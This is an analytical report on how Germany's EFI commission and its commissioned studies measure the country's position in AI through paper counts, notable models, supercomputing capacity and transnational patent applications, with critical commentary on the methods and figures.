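# How Germany's Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation measures the country's position in AI

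## The commission and its AI-related studies from 2018 to 2024

The Expertenkommission Forschung und Innovation (EFI, Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation) is an independent group of academics that advises the German federal government on research and innovation policy. In both 2022 and 2024 it had six members, all professors and most of them economists. Its chair in 2026 is Irene Bertschek of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim. Every year EFI gives the government a report, or Gutachten, on Germany's research, innovation and technological performance. Since 2008 the government has presented these reports to the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

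EFI's reports included a chapter on autonomous systems in 2018 and a commentary on the government's AI strategy in 2019. The 2022 report had a chapter on thirteen key technologies, including AI, and the 2024 report had a chapter on AI itself.

The EFI annual report contains the commission's own assessment and its recommendations to the government. EFI commissions research institutes to do much of the statistical work behind the report and publishes their studies in a series, the Studien zum deutschen Innovationssystem. Some of these studies are produced every year, such as the patent statistics in Neuhäusler and Rothengatter's *Patent applications* (2022), while others cover a subject once. A notice at the front of a commissioned study states that the institutes alone are responsible for the findings and interpretations, and that EFI had no influence on the wording. However, EFI chooses the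 subject and decides which results to include in the annual report and how to interpret them.

### How papers and patents are counted

Bibliometrics is the measurement of research by counting publications and their features. Analysts search a database for every paper that matches a list of terms, look up the addresses of the authors' institutions, and credit the paper to the countries where those institutions are. Authors' nationality is not considered, so a French computer scientist employed in Munich adds to the German count.

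Papers with authors in more than one country can be counted whole or fractionally. If a paper has three authors, one each in Germany, France and the United States, whole counting credits each country with a full paper, so the national totals add up to three although only one paper exists. Fractional counting credits each country with a third, so the totals add up to one. Whole counting measures how many papers a country contributed to, while fractional counting measures its share of the world's output. A country whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad looks larger under whole counting.

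A patent protects an invention only in the territory for which an office grants it, so a company that wants protection in several countries may have to file several times, and many companies file only at home. Counts from national patent offices therefore reflect filing habits as well as inventiveness. One remedy is to count transnational patent applications, which are those filed under the international Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) or directly at the European Patent Office, and to count each invention once. A PCT application keeps open the option to seek patents in many countries later. Because transnational applications cost money, the measure captures inventions for which the applicant expects a market abroad. It misses inventions that serve only a home market, which is a considerable limitation when that market is China.

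### Autonomous systems in 2018

For its 2018 chapter, EFI commissioned a study from the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta. *Autonomous Systems* (Youtie, Porter et al., 2018) measures Germany's position in machines that act with little human direction, a field that only partly overlaps with AI. It covers four kinds of system: smart homes, smart factories, autonomous vehicles, and autonomous vehicles in hostile environments such as the deep sea, nuclear plants and battlefields.

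No journal category or patent class covers these fields, so the team built keyword searches from the literature and from talks with experts. They treated words such as "smart" and "intelligence" as signs of autonomy but left out "automated", which can also describe a machine under remote human control. For papers, they searched the Web of Science, an index of more than 12,000 journals, proceedings and books, from 2002 to May 2017. For patents, they used the Derwent Innovation Index, which holds documents from more than 40 patent offices, and tabulated patents from 2002 to 2016. For 70 to 80% of the patent records, they obtained information on what the patents cite from Patstat, the European Patent Office's database. They used whole counting for papers. They assigned each patent to the country of the organisation that owned it and excluded patents owned by individuals from the country totals.

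| System | Papers worldwide | German papers | Share and rank | Patents worldwide | German patents | Share and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart homes | 5,878 | 326 | 5.5%, 6th | 5,415 | 27 | 0.5%, 6th |
| Smart factories | 3,729 | 627 | 17%, 2nd | 5,113 | 352 | 6.9%, 5th |
| Autonomous vehicles | 29,045 | 2,022 | 7.0%, 3rd | 6,030 | 554 | 9.2%, 5th |
| Vehicles in hostile environments | 9,536 | 455 | 4.8%, 7th | 1,832 | 131 | 7.2%, 5th |

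Smart factories were Germany's best field. China was slightly ahead over the whole period, with 654 papers, but Germany led from 2011 onwards, with 507 papers to China's 459. Youtie and colleagues attribute this to Industrie 4.0, the German initiative for networked manufacturing. German authors contributed to only 37 of the 394 most cited smart-factory papers, or 9%, about half their share of all papers in the field. This gap may be partly because four-fifths of the German papers date from 2011 or later and had less time to gather citations. In autonomous vehicles, Germany had 8.6% of the most cited papers, which was more than its share of all papers and second to the United States.

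Whole counting slightly inflates these figures. Between 13 and 23% of the German papers, depending on the field, had a co-author in one of the other countries in the comparison. Even if each of those papers involved only one foreign country, fractional counting would reduce the German totals by 7 to 12%. The other countries' totals would shrink too, so the ranks might well stay the same.

The tables of vehicle papers in the original evidently have the columns for the two periods swapped. They show Chinese output on autonomous vehicles falling by half, but Youtie and colleagues write that it more than doubled.

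The part of the study closest to AI sorts the papers into six research areas taken from a catalogue by acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering. The areas are computer vision, machine learning, data analysis, representation (models of knowledge, surroundings or behaviour), localization (which lets a machine recognise a place) and sensor fusion (which combines readings from several sensors). The table gives Germany's share of the papers in each area, with the worldwide number of papers in brackets.

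| Research area | Smart homes | Smart factories | Autonomous vehicles | Hostile environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 5.1% (137) | 25.0% (116) | 12.7% (1,051) | 11.2% (409) |
| Localization | 8.7% (127) | 24.2% (33) | 8.8% (4,346) | 5.6% (1,045) |
| Sensor fusion | 4.0% (75) | 29.4% (17) | 8.4% (947) | 5.8% (189) |
| Computer vision | 9.0% (67) | 19.6% (56) | 5.0% (578) | 1.7% (121) |
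| Machine learning | 4.5% (112) | 13.0% (46) | 9.2% (240) | 3.1% (64) |
| Data analysis | 4.9% (536) | 14.4% (292) | 9.3% (1,199) | 5.9% (525) |

From these shares, Youtie and colleagues concluded that Germany was strong in "hard technology" (representation, localization, computer vision and sensor fusion) and weak in data analysis and, for some of the systems, in machine learning. The evidence of strength is clearest for localization, where Germany's share exceeds its overall share in all four fields. In computer vision, it does so only in homes and factories. The evidence of weakness in machine learning is limited. In autonomous vehicles, by far the largest field, Germany did better in machine learning and data analysis than in its output as a whole. In the other fields, the percentages represent very few papers, since 13% of 46 smart-factory papers is six papers and 3.1% of 64 is two.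 There is stronger evidence that Germany trailed the United States, because American authors contributed to 22 to 28% of the machine-learning papers in every field.

Patent rankings depend heavily on which filings are counted. Chinese organisations held 3,138 smart-home patents, or 58% of the total, compared with Germany's 27, but most Chinese applicants filed only in China. Youtie and colleagues therefore also looked at patent families, the sets of filings that protect one invention at different offices. Of the 392 smart-factory inventions protected at five or more offices, German organisations held 62, or 16%, and Chinese organisations held two. Germany's share of all smart-factory patents was 7%.

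The same effect is stronger for autonomous vehicles. In August 2017 the Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft, an economic research institute in Cologne, published a count of PCT applications in which German organisations had filed the majority. Youtie and colleagues found a similar result when they counted only PCT documents, but Germany came fifth when they included all 40-odd offices. They preferred the wider count because PCT figures alone would have left out most of China's activity. That is a fair reason, but the wider count also includes many patents that nobody thought worth protecting abroad.

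EFI commissioned a companion study, *Studie "Autonome Systeme"* (Dumitrescu, Gausemeier and colleagues, 2018), from acatech, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the engineering institute Fraunhofer IEM. The study added health, energy and agriculture to the fields of application. According to acatech's *Study for the EFI report* (2018), it found a well-developed technology base and good transfer from research to business, but weaknesses in designing and integrating whole systems and a possible dependence on others in AI.

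### AI among the key technologies of 2022

Four years later, EFI compared Germany with other countries in thirteen key technologies, six of them digital. The numbers in its annual report, *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands 2022* (2022), come from *Schlüsseltechnologien* ("Key technologies") by Kroll, Berghäuser and colleagues (2022), a 200-page study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research (Fraunhofer ISI) that EFI had ordered for the purpose. EFI made the charts itself and credits the study under each one.

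The comparison is between the average for 2000–2002 and a later three-year average, which covers 2017–2019 for papers and 2016–2018 for transnational patent applications. Dividing the later average by the earlier one gives a growth factor, so a factor of 3 means that output tripled. The charts cover China, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and the EU-27 as a bloc, which includes Germany and France.

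China led in AI papers at the end of the period, followed by the EU-27, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Germany's output had grown by a factor of 3.2, the same as in the United States, compared with 4.0 in the United Kingdom, 7.5 in South Korea and 14.6 in China. The United States led in AI patents, followed by China, Japan, the EU-27, South Korea and Germany. Germany's growth factor of 2.8 was the lowest that EFI reported for any country, compared with 5.4 for Japan, 5.8 for the United States and 19.7 for South Korea. EFI gave no factor for China because its starting level was too low for a meaningful one.

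These factors are enough to compare the countries without absolute numbers. Germany kept pace with the United States in research, as the ratio of German to American AI papers was the same at the end of the period as at the beginning. It lost ground in patenting, where the ratio of German to American AI applications fell by about half (2.8 divided by 5.8). Against China, Germany lost ground in research as well, and the ratio of German to Chinese AI papers fell to little more than a fifth of its earlier value.

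EFI added trade figures for 2016 to 2018. The figures show revealed comparative advantage, which compares a technology's share of a country's exports with its share of world trade. Germany had a comparative disadvantage in every digital technology, and AI was among the four with the largest disadvantage.

The commission and the institute emphasised different findings. In their abstract, Kroll and colleagues write that Germany is still well placed internationally but has lost its outsized lead in important areas. EFI, writing about digital technologies in particular, described clear weaknesses and a risk to Germany's strengths in manufacturing and the life sciences, which increasingly depend on digital technology. Both readings fit the data, because Kroll and colleagues were summarising all thirteen technologies, and Germany's position was much better in production technology than in AI.

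### The 2024 verdict and the problem of comparison

On 28 February 2024, EFI handed Chancellor Olaf Scholz an annual report with a chapter devoted to AI. The headline of Stifterverband's press release, *Schlüsseltechnologie künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), was that Germany was falling behind in AI development. In the summary of the report, *Gutachten zu Forschung, Innovation und technologischer Leistungsfähigkeit Deutschlands* (2024), EFI names China and the United States as the leaders and places Germany and Europe far behind, at risk of slipping further and becoming dependent on others. It also points to the rapid recent progress of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or other content.

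The summary contains no paper or patent counts and cites no study for this verdict, so the verdict is the commission's own judgement. It agrees with the direction of the 2022 results, but the summary does not show how large the gap was or how much it had widened in the two years since.

Germany's results do not form a trend, because the subject changed each time. Germany ranked third in papers on autonomous vehicles in 2018 and fifth in papers on AI in 2022, and was far behind in 2024. A paper on the control of an underwater robot could count in 2018 without containing any AI, while a paper on machine translation would count as AI but not as an autonomous system. The search terms changed with the subject. The patent data also changed, from documents at more than 40 offices to transnational applications only. Judging by the autonomous-vehicle patents, this switch alone can move Germany several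 places. The meaning of a rank changed too, because EFI listed the EU-27 as a competitor in AI papers, where Germany's fifth place is fourth among single countries.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the same rules apply to every country and to both periods. EFI's research and innovation dashboard covers a longer run of years, and the federal government's research report, the *Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation*, takes two charts from it. *Relative Publikationsanteile Deutschlands in den Schlüsseltechnologien der Hightech Agenda Deutschland* covers AI papers from 2013 to 2023 with data from OpenAlex, an open index of research. *Relative Patentanteile Deutschlands in den Schlüsseltechnologien der Hightech Agenda Deutschland* covers AI patents from 2012 to 2022 with data from Patstat. Both charts measure specialisation, so a value above zero means that AI makes up a larger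 share of German output than of the world's. The value for publications can fall even while the number of German AI papers rises.

In February 2026 EFI published two studies on AI itself. The AIT/ISI study, by the Austrian Institute of Technology and Fraunhofer ISI, examines AI in Europe using measures that include papers and patents. The ISTARI study, by the web-data firm ISTARI.AI, counts AI organisations from the text of their websites.

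## Research papers and AI models

The AIT/ISI study provides the paper counts missing from the summary of EFI's 2024 report. In *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* ("Ways to strengthen AI research and use in Europe"), Weber, Dachs and colleagues (2026) measure research by counting both papers and influential AI models. Germany does much better in papers than in models.

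### What counts as an AI paper

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI to use when searching for papers. Different search strategies return sets of papers that differ widely in size and content, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025).

Weber and colleagues use a list of search terms that two of their co-authors, Beckert and Kroll, drew up at Fraunhofer ISI and explain in *Definition of the research and innovation field of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2024). Beckert and Kroll compared eight earlier bibliometric studies, looked at AI textbooks and degree courses, and interviewed 18 experts. They found that older lists gave too little weight to machine learning, in which programs learn from data. Newer lists covered little else and left out established approaches such as expert systems, which apply rules written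 by people. Beckert and Kroll wanted to cover both, along with applications such as robotics and machine translation.

The list of search terms includes "artificial intelligence" itself and 18 fields, among them deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing, generative AI, decision support systems and AI for robotics, with 72 narrower terms under these headings. Some terms count only in combination, so "image recognition" must appear with "artificial intelligence". Others count alone, including "random forest" and "support vector machine", two standard methods for classifying data. A medical paper that uses a random forest to predict which patients will return to hospital would count as AI research, even if it contributed nothing to AI itself.

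Beckert and Kroll tested the list of search terms before settling on it. They dropped terms with very few hits, paired terms that had too many irrelevant hits with a second term, and compared some of their results with those of other studies. They describe the list as a snapshot from November 2024 that needs regular updating.

Weber and colleagues searched Scopus, the literature database of the publisher Elsevier, for these terms and counted the matching journal articles, conference papers, reviews, letters and notes. They used a copy of the database for papers up to 2022 and the Scopus website for later years. Differences between the two sources could distort growth rates but not the 2024 ranking, which comes from the website alone.

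Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, are not among these document types. Including them would probably improve the United States' position. Beckert and Kroll cite figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2021, in which American authors accounted for 23.5% of the AI papers in preprint repositories and Chinese authors for 11.9%. China was ahead in journals and at conferences.

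Weber and colleagues assign papers to countries by the authors' institutions and use whole counting. If one author has posts in two countries, the paper counts in full for both. They chose whole counting because, in their view, nobody can divide jointly created knowledge among its authors afterwards.

### Germany's place in 2024

The table gives the number of AI papers in 2024 and the number of those on generative AI. The last column gives generative AI's share of the total.

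| Country or bloc | AI papers | Generative AI papers | Generative AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 126,784 | 10,982 | 8.7% |
| EU-27 | 63,122 | 7,378 | 11.7% |
| United States | 52,821 | 8,936 | 16.9% |
| India | 51,593 | 2,799 | 5.4% |
| United Kingdom | 17,626 | 2,301 | 13.1% |
| Germany | 14,415 | 1,935 | 13.4% |
| South Korea | 12,350 | 1,252 | 10.1% |
| Italy | 10,858 | 1,664 | 15.3% |
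| Canada | 10,426 | 1,351 | 13.0% |
| Australia | 9,052 | 1,137 | 12.6% |
| Japan | 8,580 | 985 | 11.5% |

Germany ranked fifth among countries and first within the EU, followed by Italy, France and Spain. Weber and colleagues consider this about right for the size of Germany's population and research system. German output was 27% of that of the United States and 11% of China's. India had almost caught up with the United States, and the EU-27 had been slightly ahead of the United States since 2022.

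Germany's fifth place is fairly robust. Beckert and Kroll also found Germany in fifth place when they looked up AI papers in OpenAlex. A 2023 analysis by Volker Brühl put Germany third for 2013 to 2022, with the United States well in front. Brühl used dblp, a computer science bibliography, which Beckert and Kroll suspect contains a disproportionate number of papers by Germans.

The absolute numbers are much less certain. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts about 258,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024 and attributes 17.8% of them to China. That is about 46,000 papers, just over a third of the number in the AIT/ISI study. Stanford HAI counts only computer science papers and could not assign a country to 39% of them, which explains at least part of the gap.

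### The effect of international co-authorship

In 2023, 52% of German AI papers had a co-author abroad. The figure was 48% for the EU-27, 45% for the United States, 39% for Japan, 33% for South Korea and 22% for China. Whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every country with an author on it, therefore inflates Germany's paper count by a larger proportion than China's.

A simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that every international paper involves exactly two countries and that each receives half the credit. Germany then loses half of 52%, or 26%, of its papers and drops from 14,415 to about 10,670. China loses 11% and drops from 126,784 to about 112,800. German output falls from 11.4% of China's to 9.5%. (The calculation applies the 2023 shares to the 2024 totals, because the series on co-authorship ends in 2023.)

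This hardly matters for the comparison with China, because the gap is so large, but it does matter for Germany's rank. On the same assumption, South Korea's count falls to about 10,310 papers, and Germany's lead over it shrinks from 17% to 3%. The lead might disappear, because many papers have authors in more than two countries, and this is more common for German papers than for South Korean ones. Based on the partner table for 2021 to 2023, international German papers involved an average of 1.5 of the 21 other countries listed, compared with 1.1 for international South Korean papers.

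Germany's most frequent partner is the United States, which took part in 28% of German international AI papers from 2021 to 2023. The United Kingdom took part in 18% and China in 14%, up from 8% in the second half of the 2010s. Partners in the EU took part in 47%. The share of Chinese AI papers with foreign co-authors fell from about 27% in 2020 to 22%. Weber and colleagues attribute the fall to the rapid growth of Chinese research, not to a deliberate move away from foreign partners. The number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors is still rising.

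### Generative AI

Twelve of the search terms identify papers on generative AI. They include "large language models", "foundation models" and "generative adversarial networks", an older technique often used to create images. Germany again ranked fifth, with 1,935 generative AI papers.

Weber and colleagues also compare how much of each country's AI research deals with generative AI. In their chart, Singapore ranks first with 20%, followed by the United States, Israel, Switzerland and Germany. They conclude that no country in Europe does better than Germany on this measure, although Switzerland ranks above Germany in the chart.

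Italy may also be ahead of Germany. The paper counts give Italy a share of 15.3% and Germany 13.4%, but the chart places Italy between Australia and Japan, which implies a share of about 12%. China's figures do not match either, as Weber and colleagues put its share at about 6% and the counts give 8.7%. The other countries in the table appear in the chart in the right order, so the mistake is probably in the data for Italy and China.

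The discrepancy could move China out of first place. If 6% of China's 126,784 papers are on generative AI, that is about 7,600 papers, fewer than the United States published. Germany ranks fifth on either set of figures.

Weber and colleagues also conclude that German researchers did not miss the trend towards generative AI. The data support this, since Germany's share is above the EU average of 11.7% and slightly above Britain's. However, a high share indicates specialisation, and Weber and colleagues point out that it does not measure quality.

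### Basic research and quality

To separate basic from applied research, Weber and colleagues measured the share of each country's AI papers that appeared in engineering journals in 2023. In China, India, South Korea and several other countries, the share was about half or more. In Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland, it was at most slightly more than a third. Weber and colleagues take Germany's lower share as a sign that its researchers concentrate more on basic research and can develop original AI methods as well as apply existing ones.

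The share of papers published outside engineering journals is weak evidence of how much basic research a country does. A paper in a medical journal may report the use of a standard program to read X-rays, and engineers also publish new methods. A country with a lot of medical research and little engineering would look "basic" on this measure even if its researchers did mostly applied work. The share of papers in computer science and mathematics journals would have been a better indicator, and reading a sample of papers would have been better still.

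Weber and colleagues add that China publishes ten times as many basic AI papers as Germany, but their other figures imply a factor of roughly seven. China published 8.8 times as many AI papers as Germany in 2024, and about half of the Chinese papers fall outside engineering, compared with about two thirds of the German ones.

Weber and colleagues found that Germany has one clear specialisation in applied research, robotics. More than 3% of German AI papers concern robotics, a share that only Japan exceeds. In computer vision, which includes recognising objects in images, Germany's share is below 6%, compared with more than 10% in India. They treat these results as indicative only, because the numbers are small, with 3% representing about 430 papers for Germany.

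Researchers usually measure a paper's quality by how often others cite it. Weber and colleagues left citations out because most AI papers are only two or three years old and have had little time to attract them, and because the calculation needs a complete database, which they had only up to 2022. These reasons are sound for papers from 2024 but less convincing for those from 2018, which the study also counts and which had had years to gather citations. Without citation data, the study's description of Germany as strong in generative AI research refers only to the quantity of papers.

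Other evidence is fairly favourable to Germany. Stanford HAI identified the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024 and found German institutions involved in eight. The United States had 46, China 41, Hong Kong 15, Australia 14 and the United Kingdom nine. India, which published more than three times as many AI papers as Germany, had four. Germany had 20% as many papers on the list as China, but only 11% as many AI papers overall. Counts from a list of 100 papers are volatile, though, and Australia had only two in 2023.

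### Notable models

AI research also produces models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. Beckert and Kroll had looked for a general way to tell advanced AI from ordinary AI without finding one. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is easy to compare but favours large language models over specialised systems. Test scores change with every new version. For the AIT/ISI study, Weber and colleagues used Epoch AI's database, which listed 954 notable models in May 2025.

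The study counted a model for every country with an institution or company that helped develop it. Germany came seventh in the world for 2016 to 2024. The table's figures for 2016 to 2021 are the study's totals minus its figures for 2022 to 2024.

| Country | 2016–2021 | 2022–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 60 | 42 | 102 |
| France | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| Germany | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

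Germany's weakness in AI models is recent. Until 2021, Germany and France produced almost the same number each year. Germany then continued to produce between two and three a year, while France's output grew from about three a year to ten.

Italy has more AI papers than France but no notable models. This is not the contradiction Weber and colleagues call it, because a country can have many productive university researchers and no company that builds large models. Universities and other academic institutions produced 68% of AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and academia alone produced one.

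How Europe compares with China depends on the counting method. Weber and colleagues count a model once for each European country involved, so a model with British and French developers counts twice. By this count, Europe was slightly ahead of China from 2022 to 2024. In the annual figures they take from the 2025 AI Index, China overtook Europe in 2022 and had 15 models to Europe's three in 2024. The United States leads on either method, with 40 models in 2024.

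### What makes a model notable

Weber and colleagues write that a notable model must have at least 1,000 citations, have cost more than $1 million to train and have active users. From this they infer that every entry in the database represents high-quality research.

Epoch AI's rules are looser because a model needs to meet only one criterion. The *Epoch Database Guide*, which predates the study, lists four: a record result on a recognised test, more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, or significant use. By spring 2025, shortly before Weber and colleagues made their count, Epoch AI also accepted models that had cost more than $1 million to develop. The count therefore measures a mixture of scientific influence, spending and popularity, and could include an expensive model with no citations or a record-breaking university model with no users.

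The rules have since become stricter. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a documentation page that describes the database as of June 2026, requires more than 5,000 citations. It also raises the cost criterion to 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is more than $1 million. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the database's main page, still gives the old threshold of 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* does not record when this changed. A higher citation threshold probably hurts universities most, since they can rarely qualify through spending or user numbers.

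Epoch AI's staff find models through news reports, company announcements, test results and literature reviews, and can add a model at their own discretion. They cover language and vision models better than more specialised fields. Germany specialises in robotics, so its models may be under-represented, but this could hardly explain a gap of 23 models between Germany and France in three years.

The latest country figures are for 2025 and come from Stanford HAI, which used Epoch AI's database as it stood on 12 February 2026. The United States had 50 notable models, China 30, South Korea five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom one each. The French and British models were the only two from Europe, so Germany had none. Epoch AI may still add models from 2025, since less prominent ones can take months to enter the database. Small totals also depend heavily on individual companies.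 LG AI Research, for example, produced four of the five South Korean models.

### Supercomputing capacity

Europe's shortage of models is commonly explained by a lack of computing power. Weber and colleagues examined this using the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. In November 2024, the American machines on the list had a combined capacity of almost 6.5 million teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations per second). Japan had 940,710 and Italy 849,088. Switzerland came fourth and Germany fifth, with less than half of Italy's capacity. The EU-27 together had about 2.5 million. China's low figure is unreliable because the country does not disclose all its machines.

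These figures do not explain the differences within Europe. Italy had the most capacity but no notable models, while France contributed to 31 models from 2022 to 2024 without ranking among the top seven countries for capacity. The figures are also two years old, and a single large machine can change the ranking.

The Top500 is a poor measure of the computing power available for AI. Operators submit their own results, and many of the listed machines are used for weather forecasting, physics and other sciences. Stanford HAI reports that most of the recent growth in AI computing has taken place in the data centres of large technology companies. These companies do not have to submit their systems to the list.

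## Patent applications

Germany does much better in AI patents than in AI models. From 2020 to 2022, German applicants filed more than twice as many AI patent applications as British or French applicants, although Britain and France each contributed to far more notable models. Part of the reason is that patent counts reflect some kinds of AI much better than others.

### How the AIT/ISI study counts patents

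Weber and colleagues searched Patstat, which covers more than 80 patent offices, for the same AI terms they had used for papers. They counted transnational applications and dated each one by the year the applicant first filed for the invention anywhere in the world. This is the earliest date on record and so the closest to the invention.

A patent application counts toward the country of the applicant, usually a company, rather than the country of the inventors. If engineers in Munich invent something and their American parent company files the application, it counts as American. German subsidiaries of foreign companies count as German, and two of them, IBM Deutschland and NEC Laboratories Europe, are among the ten largest German applicants. Weber and colleagues used whole counting, as they did for papers.

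The data end with 2022. Patent offices publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, and the study used the edition of Patstat released in January 2025.

### What patents leave out

The European Patent Office (EPO) does not grant patents for computer programs "as such", which rules out much of AI. It accepts computer-implemented inventions only if they belong to a technical field and solve a specific technical problem by technical means. A neural network that controls a car's brakes could qualify, while a program that only writes better letters probably could not. According to Weber and colleagues, the US patent office allows patents on programs as such.

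This exclusion gives software companies that sell mainly in Europe less reason to file. It has less effect on companies that build AI into machines, vehicles and medical equipment, and Germany has many of them. It does not remove American software from the count, because a PCT application counts even if it never reaches the EPO.

Some of the most important AI companies also choose to file few patent applications. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency that administers the PCT, reports in *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* that OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, mostly for product features rather than model design. The German engineering company Bosch had 368 patent families in generative AI alone. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. Bosch's higher count does not mean it is ahead of OpenAI in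 generative AI, and comparing countries by their patent counts requires the same caution.

### Germany's count and its share

The table gives the number of applications in two three-year periods and each country's share of the world total. The growth factor is the later number divided by the earlier one.

| Country or bloc | 2010–2012 | 2020–2022 | Growth factor | Share 2010–2012 | Share 2020–2022 |
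|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 981 | 8,915 | 9.1 | 30% | 29% |
| China | 174 | 8,350 | 48.0 | 5% | 27% |
| EU-27 | 635 | 4,706 | 7.4 | 19% | 15% |
| Japan | 1,064 | 3,923 | 3.7 | 32% | 13% |
| South Korea | 270 | 3,268 | 12.1 | 8% | 11% |
| Germany | 230 | 1,709 | 7.4 | 7% | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 103 | 799 | 7.8 | 3% | 3% |
| Netherlands | 103 | 764 | 7.4 | 3% | 2% |
| France | 120 | 724 | 6.0 | 4% | 2% |
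| Sweden | 42 | 583 | 13.9 | 1% | 2% |

Germany ranked fifth among countries, the same place as in EFI's 2022 comparison, and accounted for more than a third of the EU's applications.

Germany's count rose 7.4-fold between 2010–2012 and 2020–2022, but its share of the world total fell from 7% to 5.5% because the world total grew faster. Germany's counts and shares imply that the world total rose 9.4-fold, from about 3,300 applications to about 31,000.

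Most of the pressure on Germany's share of applications came from China. Without Chinese applications, the world total grew from about 3,130 to about 22,650, or 7.2-fold, and Germany kept pace. Japan lowers this growth figure because it had the most applications in the first period and grew by far the least. Without Japan as well, the total grew about 9-fold, faster than Germany's applications. Applications from the United States, South Korea and Sweden also grew faster than Germany's.

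### Who files

Large industrial companies file most of Germany's AI patent applications. These were the ten largest applicants from 2020 to 2022:

| Applicant | AI applications | AI share of all its applications |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 293 | 8% |
| Robert Bosch | 220 | 5% |
| Siemens Healthcare | 107 | 26% |
| Volkswagen | 53 | 5% |
| Bayer | 40 | 8% |
| Fraunhofer | 36 | 3% |
| BMW | 35 | 2% |
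| SAP | 33 | 16% |
| IBM Deutschland | 29 | 6% |
| NEC Laboratories Europe | 29 | 27% |

Together they had 875 applications, about half the German total. Siemens and its medical technology business account for roughly a quarter, including the 21 applications under the name Siemens Healthineers. Germany's rank in AI patents thus depends heavily on a few companies, as does South Korea's number of notable models. AI's share of Siemens's own applications has risen to 8%, from 1% in 2000–2002.

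Weber and colleagues also ranked applicants by the share of AI in their applications, leaving out those with fewer than five AI applications. Metamorphosis, a medical technology company in Paderborn with 45 employees, leads the German list with eight AI applications out of 16. The software company Celonis follows with ten out of 30. Most of the others are large companies or their subsidiaries. Carl Zeiss, in tenth place, has a share of 15%.

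AI makes up at least 83% of the patent applications of every company on the American list and at least 71% for every applicant on the Chinese one. Many of these applicants are small or medium-sized companies, such as Arize AI in the United States, with about 120 employees, and Infervision, a Chinese medical technology company with about 200. Weber and colleagues conclude that technology transfer, the movement of research results into business, relies more on start-ups and spin-offs in the United States and China.

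The lists cover too few applications to support this conclusion. The ten American companies together filed 116 AI applications, or 1.3% of the American total, and the ten Chinese applicants filed 62, or 0.7%. The lists do not show who filed the other 99%, which matters far more. The threshold of five applications also means that a company with five, all on AI, scores 100%, while a German start-up with four does not appear.

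The size of the country also affects the percentages. The United States had five times as many AI applications as Germany, so it probably had more small companies that reached the threshold. Picking the ten most specialised from a larger group yields higher percentages even if specialised companies are equally common in both countries.

Some individual entries also have problems. The Chinese list includes a university and two companies called Shenrui Bolian, one in Beijing and one in Hangzhou, each with five AI applications and a share of 83%. They may be two branches of one company that filed jointly, and whole counting would then list the same applications twice. Weber and colleagues name Japan among the countries with highly specialised applicants, but the Japanese list resembles the German one. Its shares range from 89% for the chip designer LeapMind to 17% for Fujitsu.

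A second set of lists, for 2000–2002, ranks applicants by their number of AI applications, although the heading describes them as the most AI-intensive companies. The apparent shift in the United States from large companies such as Kodak and IBM to start-ups is therefore partly a result of sorting the lists for the two periods differently.

The lists show that the United States and China have small, specialised AI companies that seek patents abroad, and that few such German companies reached five applications. Determining whether these companies' technology came from universities, larger companies or their own staff would require data on how each company began.

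### Joint patents

In the most recent data, more than 30% of German AI patents had a co-inventor in another country, compared with about 15% of all German patents. The AI share was higher than in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea or the EU-27. It was particularly low in Japan and South Korea, as it is for patents generally.

Weber and colleagues interpret the figure as measuring how intensively a country's inventors cooperate internationally. It does not distinguish cooperation between organisations from teamwork within one company. A Siemens application with inventors in Germany and the United States would count as a joint patent even if all of them worked for Siemens. Since large multinational companies file so many of Germany's AI applications, teamwork within companies may explain some of the gap between AI and other fields, but Weber and colleagues do not test this.

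The table gives the share of Germany's joint AI patents that involved each of its main partners. A patent with inventors in three countries counts once for each pair of countries.

| Partner | 2015–2017 | 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 38% | 32% |
| China | 5% | 7% |
| Switzerland | 2% | 7% |
| France | 13% | 6% |
| India | 2% | 6% |
| Sweden | 6% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 4% |

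The United States remained by far Germany's most important partner, while France and the United Kingdom became less important and India and Switzerland became more important. The percentages for the earlier period are less reliable because they come from only 133 pairings, compared with 638 in the later period. EU countries accounted for 37% of the later pairings and took part in 47% of Germany's international work on AI papers.

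Joint patents inflate the country totals less than joint papers do, because a foreign co-inventor does not add a second country to the count if a single company files the application.

### The fall after 2020

AI patent applications worldwide numbered about 800 a year from 2000 to 2010. From 2015 they rose by almost 2,000 every year, peaked in 2020 and then fell. China overtook the United States in 2018 and stayed ahead until 2021, but its applications then dropped so sharply that the United States regained the lead in 2022. Weber and colleagues suggest that the pandemic caused the worldwide fall. They attribute an even steeper drop in applications for industrial AI, such as robotics and automation, to China's strict pandemic restrictions.

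The study's own data give reason to doubt that the pandemic explains the fall in AI patent applications in 2021 and 2022. Applications from the United Kingdom, South Korea and Sweden did not fall in those years, although the pandemic affected all three countries. Patent applications for generative AI rose steeply from 2021.

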